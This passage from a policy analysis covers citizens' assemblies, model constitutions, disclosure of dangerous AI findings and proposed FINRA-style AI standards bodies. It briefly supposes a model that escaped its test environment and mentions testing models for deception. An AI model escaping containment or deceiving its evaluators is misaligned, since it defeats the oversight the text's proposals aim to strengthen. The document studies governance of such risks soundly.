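| Meta's forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Organisers recruited samples meant to match each population |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | A survey company recruited them, with quotas |
| Meta's two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each | Organisers recruited samples, as in 2022 |
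| Belgian government's panel on AI, 2024 | 60 | Lottery |
| Stanford's poll on Colorado's AI law, 2025 | 202 across the country and 52 in Colorado | Organisers recruited a sample |
| Anthropic's interviews with Claude users, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 in 159 countries | Users chose to answer |
| Engaged California, 2026 | More than 2,700 | Volunteers, with a lottery among them for live discussions |

In 2023, Anthropic ran the first exercise to use public votes in training a model. Participants voted on one another's proposals online but did not discuss them. Anthropic and its partner, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, turned the most popular proposals into a constitution, which is a written set of principles that a developer trains its model to follow. They then trained an experimental model on it. About half of the content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The resulting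 model was less biased in some areas than the standard one, according to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*.

In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution it was using. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution it published in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model but not from the public.

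In 2023, OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that programme, complains that it never led to anything on the scale OpenAI could support. Meta's forums have lasted longer, and Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that they have grown into a consortium of several companies. Rose worked on the forums at Meta, so he has a reason to think well of them. Neither he nor Landemore names a product decision that the forums changed.

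The Belgian panel had the best claim to represent a population, but it came too late to influence the European Union's AI Act, the main law on its subject. Negotiators had settled the Act two months before the panel first met in February 2024. Stanford's poll dealt with a Colorado law that was still open to change, but not with frontier models. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law covers algorithms that make decisions about people. The poll included only 52 Coloradans, so its margin of error for the state was about 14 points. Colorado has since replaced the law.

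### Engaged California

In May 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom opened Engaged California, a state programme for online public discussion, to every resident for the first time. The subject was how AI affects work and the economy. A questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July, followed by small-group discussions, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). More than 2,700 people contributed, according to the programme's *What we heard*.

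The Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) promised that the live groups would reflect the state's workforce. Officials drew the members by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and asked to join, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. This kept officials from picking their favourites, but it left out anyone who had never visited the website. A Miami Herald opinion article went further than the governor's office and called the groups "random and representative", but they were random only among people who had asked to join.

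If half of Californians are worried about AI, and worried people are three times as likely as others to sign up, three quarters of the volunteers will be worried, and so will about three quarters of any group drawn from them. Balancing the group by age and region won't correct this if worried people are common in every age group and region. A larger sample won't correct it either. A random sample of 2,700 people from the whole state would have a margin of error of about 2 points, but a sample of 2,700 volunteers would still overstate the share of worried people by about 25 points.

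Climate Assembly UK had some of the same trouble, since about 94 per cent of the households it invited produced no volunteer. It could partly correct for this because it knew how worried the public was about climate change and set its quotas to match. California could have done the same with a question from a good poll. Jeffery Marino, who directs the office that runs the programme, acknowledged to Government Technology that the results depend on how well the state publicises it. In an earlier round for state employees, about 1,450 of more than 247,000 took part.

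The report came out on 13 October. The three themes with the strongest support were making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. One participant wanted models tested for bias before release, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). These answers cover much more than jobs, which suggests that participants were willing to go beyond the question they had been asked.

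The panels' effect on policy is hard to find so far. An executive order of May 2026 told state agencies to use the findings "to the extent practicable", which lets agencies decide how much to use. In November Newsom recommended stronger oversight of AI developers, but those proposals came from a separate executive order, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Newsom, who started Engaged California, leaves office in January 2027. AB 2103, a bill analysed by the California Legislature, proposed writing Engaged California into law so that it could continue after he leaves.

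### A council to choose model constitutions

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using federal contracts to give a randomly selected panel some power over AI developers. A representative group of 100 Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions, and a developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of them. Frazier expects that few developers would give up the contracts to avoid this requirement, and that businesses and other users would come to prefer models that met the same standard.

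The council would choose constitutions but not write them. Developers, research organisations and universities could submit proposed constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would analyse the proposals without selecting any. It could also call the council back if models changed so much that a constitution no longer worked.

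This is a sensible division of labour. People don't need to know how models are trained to judge, for example, whether a model should help a user write political propaganda. The council's decision would also have consequences even if a developer disliked it, which was not true of any of the company forums.

Frazier does not specify the voting rule, which could decide the result. Suppose 60 members prefer permissive constitutions, 40 prefer cautious ones, and each member has three votes. The 60 can choose all three constitutions. Under a proportional rule, the 40 would get one, but developers could still ignore it because they need to adopt only one of the three.

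The government is also a buyer of AI models and may object to limits on their use, as the Department of Defense did in its dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance. If the council chose three constitutions that forbade such surveillance, the government would have a strong incentive to exempt its security agencies or abolish the council. The council would also have no say over whether a company should train a more dangerous model, because a constitution governs only how a model behaves.

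### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both governments and frontier developers. Their argument starts from the problem that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both want a slowdown, but neither company can safely slow down alone.

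Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will leave too. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

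Some invented payoffs show what would have to change. Two developers get 4 each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If a developer thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing down is better when p is above two thirds. Nobody has to force the developers to slow down if each has good enough reason to trust the other to do so.

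Landemore and Tang think this trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides find credible, a role the assembly would fill. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could do some of the verification. But a rival company has little reason to rely on evaluators the developer engages, and a rival government has even less.

The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better however much the developers trust each other, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump seems to see the competition that way. Hendrix quotes him as telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". An assembly might persuade people that a lead is worth less than he thinks, but seeing both sides keep a promise would not be enough to stop the race.

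Ordinary people can't inspect a data centre, so the assembly would have to rely on technical evaluators for its facts. Beijing might distrust those evaluators even if citizens chosen by lot heard their evidence. A fair draw would also be difficult. If seats were proportional to world population, a 100-member assembly would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The Chinese government could prevent organisers from drawing its citizens freely, or punish members for their votes.

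Landemore's slightly earlier plan, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, was faster but relied more on the companies. It had three stages:

- Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and draft a statement of principles within months.
- People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
- Local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could approve, amend or replace the text.

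Landemore acknowledges that the users would not represent humanity and that the final text would bind nobody in law. She also cites *The Economist*'s investigation of 25 models, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries and that the models compressed the range of moral views. The companies would control the first stage, and the September essay gives a good reason to object to that. If evaluators engaged by a developer cannot reassure its rivals, a consultation run on the developer's own chatbot probably can't either.

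### Panels compared with campaigners

A panel's great advantage over an advocacy group is that its members don't need grants, and few of them hope for a job at a developer. Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the democracy organisation DemNext, says in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that people drawn by lot, unlike politicians, don't raise campaign money or worry about re-election, so lobbyists have less to offer them. A well-run panel also includes people whom advocacy groups rarely recruit, such as a lorry driver who has never thought much about AI.

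But Austin argues that AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A panel can closely resemble the public, yet the public has no way to dismiss it. Its members' authority does not come from voters, although everyone in the draw had a chance of serving, which is not true of any nonprofit's board.

Advocacy groups can keep track of a developer's promises after a citizens' panel has disbanded. Suppose a panel recommends in October that a developer disclose its serious incidents, and the developer promises to do so by the following summer. The panel will have disbanded by then, but a digital-rights group will still have the promise on file, and its lawyer may remember how the company got out of its last promise. Common Sense Media pursued one set of rules for chatbots through a vetoed bill, a ballot measure and a new law. No panel could have kept up that effort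 for so long, whatever the group gave up in its bargain with OpenAI.

Citizens' panels also suit different questions than established organizations do. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* recommends using assemblies before an emergency to set the limits within which officials can act quickly, and afterwards to review whether they acted legitimately. A panel could decide, for example, how much risk of disaster is worth accepting for faster medical research. It would be the wrong body to diagnose why a model had escaped its test environment that morning, because a civil-rights group or an evaluator would know more and could start the same day.

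Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Its interim secretariat is Connected by Data, which helped organise the 2023 letter against the Bletchley summit. Campaigners and citizens' panels can work together, but if campaigners set up a panel, someone else would need to choose its witnesses.

### Orderly discussion and open challenge

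Cohen and Suzor fear that panels may crowd out a less polite kind of participation. A panel encourages its members to exchange reasons and look for a common good. If the organisers prize agreement, the final report may hide that some people gave up or never had a chance to object. People who speak confidently in meetings have an advantage, and a facilitator may miss what somebody means by staying silent or refusing to take part. Members also have to guess at the circumstances of people who are absent, which is especially hard when almost anyone may use the model.

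Such a report can also help a company deflect criticism. Suppose a developer asks 200 people how its chatbot should explain that it is keeping their conversations, and publishes a favourable account of what they agreed. A privacy group then objects that the company should not keep the conversations at all. The developer can reply that it has already consulted the public, even though it never let the participants discuss that option. Outside groups therefore still need the means to challenge the company. Cohen and Suzor add that organising lets people pool money and build political skills, whereas the skills a panel's members gain mostly leave with them when the panel ends.

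Later deliberative democrats, in work that Cohen and Suzor cite, have accepted part of this criticism. They allow for different ways of speaking, including stories and anger, and ask a panel to clarify a disagreement instead of playing it down. A panel can publish its vote counts and let the losing side write its own account. Cohen and Suzor reply that people may still be left out when a company runs the process.

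Deliberative democrats can also point to Ireland, where campaigners fought over abortion for decades before the citizens' assembly met and again in the referendum that followed. The assembly gave politicians a considered recommendation without replacing either fight. Voters made the final decision, and nobody could use the assembly to claim that the matter was closed. A developer that consults its users and then decides alone offers neither protection, so Cohen and Suzor's objection is much stronger against company forums than against panels that answer to a parliament or lead to a public vote.

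### Who sets the agenda and picks the experts

Random selection would do little to protect the council's members from influence if everything they read came from people with an interest in their choice. A company would find it easier to influence the one official who writes the briefing than to find and persuade 51 of 100 strangers. Under Frazier's proposal, experts in government and industry would prepare the council's training materials, with CAISI in a central role, and developers would supply many of the constitutions.

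An assembly's agenda matters as much as its briefing. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, raises the concern that in most countries an assembly on AI would not discuss safety at all. It gives the hypothetical example of a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a problem for later, a verdict politicians could have cited for years. A civil-rights group could have the opposite concern, that organisers who fear a catastrophe would spend almost all the time on it and leave little for discrimination.

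Organisers can also shape the result after people have commented. A language model helps Engaged California's staff find themes in the comments and sort them for the final report. If 40 people describe 40 different problems with automated scheduling, the model may file them all under "jobs", and a legislator reading the report won't see the detail. Publishing the original comments, without names, would let outsiders check the sorting.

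It is probably safest to split these powers. A parliament could set the question, and rival groups, including a developer, a civil-rights group and a catastrophic-risk organisation, could each name some of the witnesses and correct errors in the briefing. Panel members also need some control. They could reserve one day in five for subjects and witnesses they choose, after they have learned enough to notice what the organisers left out.

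## Who may see dangerous findings

An overseer needs facts about a company's models to check the company, but some of those facts would help an attacker. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model explained how to make a nerve agent. To confirm the report, someone who knows enough chemistry to tell whether the method would work has to read the model's answer, and everyone who reads it then has the recipe. Details like these, which would help someone cause serious harm if published, are hazardous capability information.

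Ayres and Braithwaite wanted every member of a public-interest group to see what the regulator sees, but accepted that this could not work in a field as secret as chemical weapons. Frontier developers faced this problem in two large cases in 2026, giving first access to other technology companies in one and to the US government in the other.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Haeck and Clark (2026) report in *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model* that there were dozens of technology partners. The organisations Anthropic named included Apple, Microsoft, Google, several security companies, the bank JPMorgan Chase and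 the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Starting with organisations that maintain software that others rely on made sense if the aim was to fix as many flaws as possible in a few weeks.

None of the named partners was a union, a consumer group or a civil-rights organisation, and Anthropic also left out many European regulators. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic then declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman replied that the EU would get access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. OpenAI gave the Commission access to its new model before those powers began. European regulators' ability to examine a dangerous American model that spring therefore depended on which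 company had made it.

Critics objected to one company having this much power over other people's security. Зеркало.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of Politico's reporting, portrays Europe as an outsider trying to interpret the little information it gets from the US. The choice of partners can also affect competition. If two companies sell record systems to hospitals and only the larger one gets the model, the smaller one's customers stay exposed to flaws it hasn't been told about. Partners also come to depend on their access to the model. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that defenders gain from such models only while their access is reliable, and the US government later made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

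A general release in April would have given criminals the same abilities, so these objections don't justify one. They are stronger as objections to how Anthropic drew up the list, since no law required anyone outside the company to approve it.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The second case concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. While testing models they had not yet released, Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in some of the methods now used online, and the news spread in stages.

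| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it |
|---|---|
| From the summer | The National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal testing centre CAISI, from the companies |
| By 2 December | Other large technology companies, in private briefings |
| 2 December | The public, in a short warning from three US government bodies |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, through classified channels |
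| 5 December | The public again, when Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries |

The account of the summer talks comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. According to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of VandeHei's report, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all did. The NSA also reviews unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

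Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) lists the eight companies that backed the warning of 2 December: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Meanwhile, European Union officials were trying to reassure the public without reliable information of their own. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel wondered whether anyone would ever publish the algorithms.

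The NSA was an awkward choice to be told first because, although it protects sensitive American networks, it also intercepts foreign communications and can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. In this case it seems to have pushed for openness, since VandeHei reports that it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected. A bank in Brazil would still have reason to want someone outside the NSA to be told too.

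### What an outside group could verify

Anthropic (2026) published the joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The two companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders could not check this without the dates.

The best confirmation came from Britain. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. A second government's endorsement adds some weight, but Britain had learned of the discovery from the first government. Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

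Independent experts were little help to the public. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the agency in charge of civilian cryptography standards said almost nothing. He understands that the outsiders who know the details are "sworn to secrecy" and would lose access to further information if they spoke. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had left the Global Network Initiative in 2013 because companies could not tell it about secret government orders, and now it again lacked the main facts. It could still usefully tell people to keep their software up to date, as Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy (2026) did in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You*, because that advice didn't require knowing what the weaknesses were.

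Anthropic handled another set of results that autumn very differently. On 16 November it shared findings about newer cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers, with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG lists 21 cryptographers, who serve in a personal capacity and work at universities and companies in America, Europe and Singapore. Two weeks later Anthropic published the findings and CIRG published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), so anyone with the training could check both. The assessment found no practical threat to the current standards.

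Anthropic had also published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) in July, about attacks that affected no systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a member of the review group, explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) how outsiders can test such claims. If an attack runs from start to finish, its discoverer can send the code to anyone who doubts it. Subtler results need a formal proof and experts to confirm that it proves the right thing. Outsiders had neither the code nor a proof for the December discoveries, which mattered far more to ordinary users.

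### Five ways to share a dangerous finding

A developer, or a law, can let outsiders see a dangerous finding in several ways, and each brings in a different set of people.

| Arrangement | Who could take part |
|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone, though some groups would need to hire an expert |
| Summary with redactions | Anyone can read it; only those who saw the original can check it |
| Tiers of access | Whoever the developer or regulator admits to each tier, so far mostly companies and evaluators |
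| Security-cleared delegates | Mainly technical and national-security specialists from the country concerned |
| Delayed release | A few specialists at first, everyone later |

Full publication is fairest to groups without contacts in Washington or San Francisco, and it lets other experts correct mistakes. It suits findings that would be of little use to an attacker, which include most of what civil-rights groups and unions want to know, such as whether a hiring model rejects too many women.

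When the public gets only a redacted summary, it depends on whoever saw the full text, as it does with METR's reports on Anthropic. Such a summary would be easier to trust if two readers with different interests, such as a safety evaluator and a civil-liberties lawyer, had seen the original and signed the summary.

Access tiers can be based on trust or on subject. OpenAI based them on trust for its Astra model. It planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to approved testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Sorting by subject would admit more kinds of overseer. A union could examine everything about software that monitors staff without seeing tests on pathogens, and a consumer group could see complaints about children. If tiers depended on trust alone, both groups would probably be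 in the lowest tier for every subject.

Delayed release has a long history in computer security, where researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) defends waiting and wants journalists and policymakers to rely on independent cryptographers in the meantime. She admits that the review group's own website, which promised a statement before the findings were public, set off some of the speculation it was meant to prevent. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by 5 December the mixed messages had left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and that cryptocurrencies had plunged.

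A delay in publishing also needs an end date, which is hard to set when repairs take years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace the weak cryptography in their own systems by the middle of 2027, but Britain's timetable gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Publishing once the two companies have finished could expose a hospital that still needs three more years. If publication waited for the hospital, the public wouldn't learn of the finding until well after most of the people who decided to withhold it had changed jobs.

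### Who gets through vetting

Government clearance is the strictest of these filters. Applicants for a US clearance normally need to be US citizens and to have a sponsoring agency or contractor. Investigators then look into their debts, drug use and foreign contacts, which can take many months. A former NSA analyst who now works for an AI evaluator may have held a clearance for years, while a union official has probably never needed one and a researcher in Nairobi normally can't get one. Britain's agency learned of the cryptographic discovery through an intelligence partnership, a route open to a few allied governments but not to foreign civil-society groups.

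A representative who obtains clearance would also lose most of her accountability to the members she represents, though she would still be authorised to speak for them. They could vote her out, but she would commit a crime if she told them what she had learned, so they could not judge whether she had served them well.

Private confidentiality agreements are more flexible. Anthropic could share its November results with cryptographers without checking their citizenship. But these agreements let the company choose the readers, and a reader who wants to see the next result has a reason not to annoy the company.

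The size of citizens' panels makes leaks more likely. If each person who knows a secret has a 1 per cent chance of letting it slip within a year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is 6 per cent with six people and 63 per cent with 100. Vetting would also make a randomly drawn panel less representative, because people with relatives abroad or unpaid debts would drop out more often than others.

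In American espionage trials, randomly selected jurors may see classified evidence without a security clearance. But a jury has only twelve members and a few alternates, and judges often let the government substitute a summary for the most sensitive documents. A panel of 100 could take on the easier task of setting disclosure rules in advance. For example, it could decide how long a company may hide a weakness from people whose medical records are at risk, and it would not need to learn about any actual weakness to do so.

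### Security-cleared advocates in British courts

British courts have tried to represent people who may not see the evidence against them. A 1997 law lets a special tribunal hear secret intelligence in deportation cases while the person facing deportation and their lawyers are out of the room. A security-cleared barrister, called a special advocate, stays and argues on the person's behalf.

The advocate can question the intelligence and argue that the government should disclose more of it. If the tribunal agrees and the government refuses, the government can't rely on that material. A similar rule would suit AI. A developer that wanted a regulator to accept secret evidence of its model's safety would have to satisfy a security-cleared opponent or do without the evidence.

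The weakness of this arrangement is that once the advocate has seen the secret file, she generally can't discuss the case with the person she represents unless the tribunal allows it. If the file places him in Leeds on 3 May, for example, she can't ask him where he was that day without permission. Under the 1997 law, she is also not responsible to him. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights and then the House of Lords held, in cases about detention and control orders, that the person must learn enough of the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

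Unions, consumer groups and civil-rights groups could share such a delegate in AI oversight. They would choose her from a list of cleared lawyers and scientists, brief her before she saw anything, and later receive the gist of the finding. For example, they might learn that a model had failed a test on biological weapons and that the company had released it after adding a safeguard. They would not learn how to make the weapon, but they could ask who had tested the safeguard. Foreign groups could brief her too, although they could not easily supply the delegate. This arrangement is much better than excluding the groups, but she might still misjudge what they would have wanted, and they might never find out.

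### Embarrassment and irreversible harm

Companies can use safety as an excuse to hide their mistakes. A developer that had ignored a warning for six months would have a reason to withhold the warning's date as well as its contents. Government officials who approved a model may also not want the public to see a test it failed.

Wrongly withholding a finding is easier to correct than wrongly publishing one, because a regulator can release it later but nobody can recall a method of attack once thousands of people have copied it. This justifies a period of secrecy, whose length depends on how soon a repair will make publication safe. If publishing a flaw early carried a 2 per cent chance of a $10 billion attack, the expected loss would be $200 million. Suppose secrecy costs customers $20 million a month because they keep paying for a product they would otherwise leave. Waiting six months for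 a repair would then cost $120 million and be worthwhile. If the repair took a year, waiting would cost $240 million, so publishing at once would be better.

Delay also causes irreversible harm. Someone may already be copying a journalist's encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. She can't take those messages back, and a general warning to update her software isn't enough for her to decide whether to stop sending more.

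Overseers can avoid much of the conflict by separating how an attack works from how the company behaved. Critics mostly need to know when the company found the problem, whom it told and what it did next, rather than the method an attacker would need. The two kinds of information sometimes overlap, since the date of a discovery may help a rival guess how hard the problem was to find, but an approximate date would usually be enough to check whether the company acted promptly.

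### Deciding what stays secret

An independent person should decide what to redact, because a developer can't fairly judge which of its own failures are dangerous to publish. A retired judge with a technical adviser could hear the company and a delegate with security clearance in private, then rule line by line. Neither the judge nor the adviser should hope for work from the company. The NSA could give useful evidence, but it would be a poor choice to make the decision because it has an interest in other countries' secrets.

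A public log would record each time a finding is withheld. Each entry could give the general subject, the month, the reason for secrecy, the kinds of people who have seen the finding, and the date of the next review. Consumer groups and foreign regulators could then notice that one company withholds ten times as much as its rivals, or that no one outside the government has seen any of what it withholds. Even these entries can reveal too much. An entry reading "cryptography" in August would have started the December panic four months early, so the judge would need the power to delay an entry briefly.

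CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent. This kind of openness may carry less risk and would show outsiders how thoroughly a company had looked, but it could also steer attackers towards untested systems.

Every secret should also have an expiry date. The finding would then become public unless the company or the government persuaded the judge to extend the secrecy, and each extension would appear in the log. Preneel would at least have a date on which somebody had to answer his question. The company could deposit a sealed copy with a court on the day it reported the finding, so that nobody could alter the account before publication.

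## The oversight boards proposed in 2026

The oversight bodies proposed in 2026 differ mostly in how they would be appointed and funded. Several of the plans copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning that the industry funds it and it writes and enforces rules for that industry. It operates under a government agency.

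### FINRA's board and the agency above it

FINRA's by-laws allow for 16 to 25 governors. Brokerage firms elect seven of them: three from small firms, three from large firms and one from a mid-size firm. Three more come from particular parts of the industry, such as investment funds, and the chief executive also has a seat. Public governors fill the rest and must outnumber the industry governors. They can't have significant business ties to a brokerage, though someone who retired from one a few years ago may qualify.

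Investors have no vote on FINRA's public governors. A committee recommends candidates to represent the public, and the existing governors appoint them. By contrast, when Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, it gave all five appointments to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and let only two members be accountants.

The SEC doesn't choose FINRA's governors, but it has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and it hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Firms can't escape FINRA by resigning, because nearly all brokers who deal with the public have to belong.

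Public members gained more seats on the board of FINRA's predecessor after a scandal. In 1994 two finance professors reported that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police those dealers. The organization agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. The professors could spot the pattern because share prices were public. Outsiders would find it harder to catch an AI self-regulator that was lenient with its members, because test results for unreleased AI models are not public.

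### The plan from Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI, modeled on FINRA, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. The federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from. At first, developers would volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for hacking ability, biological threats and signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before being released in the United States. The body would first design tests with the developers and later write its own, which it would keep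 secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

Hassabis doesn't say how many seats there would be, who would fill them or whether the independent members would be a majority. Even the term "open-source representatives" is ambiguous. It could mean volunteers who maintain free software or employees of Meta, which has published the parameters of many of its models. The two groups might want quite different rules.

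The plan has no seat for civil-rights groups, unions, consumer advocates, people abroad or citizens chosen by lot. Hassabis says technologists alone shouldn't settle the economic and philosophical questions that AI raises, but he treats those questions as separate from the body's technical work. That separation works for testing whether a model can write a computer virus, but not for deciding how much risk is too much or whether a whole industry should slow down.

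The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also published plans. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that they and Hassabis all wanted independent testing and an American-led body, but disagreed about the US government's role. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

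### A Standards Authority without the government

The federal plan then stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order, but it didn't win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, also opposed the idea. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

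Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The companies do not appear to have launched it by early December.

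What outsiders know about its leadership comes from unnamed sources. A Chinese summary of The Information's report by 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists people whom the working group had discussed for chief executive, chair and other posts:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
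- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a possible scientific adviser
- Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and an adviser to CAISI, the federal testing centre, also as a possible scientific adviser

The organisers hadn't yet approached some of these people, and others may have dropped out of consideration.

If the list is accurate, the organisers wanted technical ability and people whom both American parties would take seriously. They also drew on a small circle. METR began as Barnes's team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. The Standards Authority would certify outside auditors, so Barnes could end up advising on whether to certify METR's competitors. Christiano would advise a body that oversees OpenAI while helping to govern the foundation that controls OpenAI.

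None of the six comes from a civil-rights organisation, a union or a consumer group. The reported plan also has no place for elected employees, people from other countries or citizens chosen by lot. Catastrophic-risk researchers are the only public-interest candidates with a likely route to a seat, and the companies would pick them as individuals.

Besides certifying auditors, the authority would decide which models need evaluating, set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and define what companies must do to keep their voluntary promises. The working group was still debating whether the authority should run tests itself, since some members thought CAISI lacked the resources. Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of reviews, but standards written by three of their competitors could apply to them later. Some people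 in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to new companies.

Leaving out the government weakens the comparison with FINRA. A brokerage that defies FINRA can lose the right to deal with the public, whereas a developer could apparently leave the Standards Authority and keep selling models. Competition law might also make it hard for the authority to organise the slowdown that Hassabis had in mind. Courts have often protected stock exchanges' rules from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them. Three rivals who agreed to delay their products without an agency supervising them could look like a cartel, even if they were trying to prevent a disaster.

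### Composition drift and public trust

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy criticize the FINRA model in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, but they think a body of this kind that reports to the SEC could be a reasonable solution if its designers get the details right. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published their article in July, when the White House was still considering a federal version. The objections to the model are stronger against a body without government oversight.

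Companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them, and those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. The public majority on FINRA's board is supposed to guard against similar financial pressure, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board loses sight of the public's priorities.

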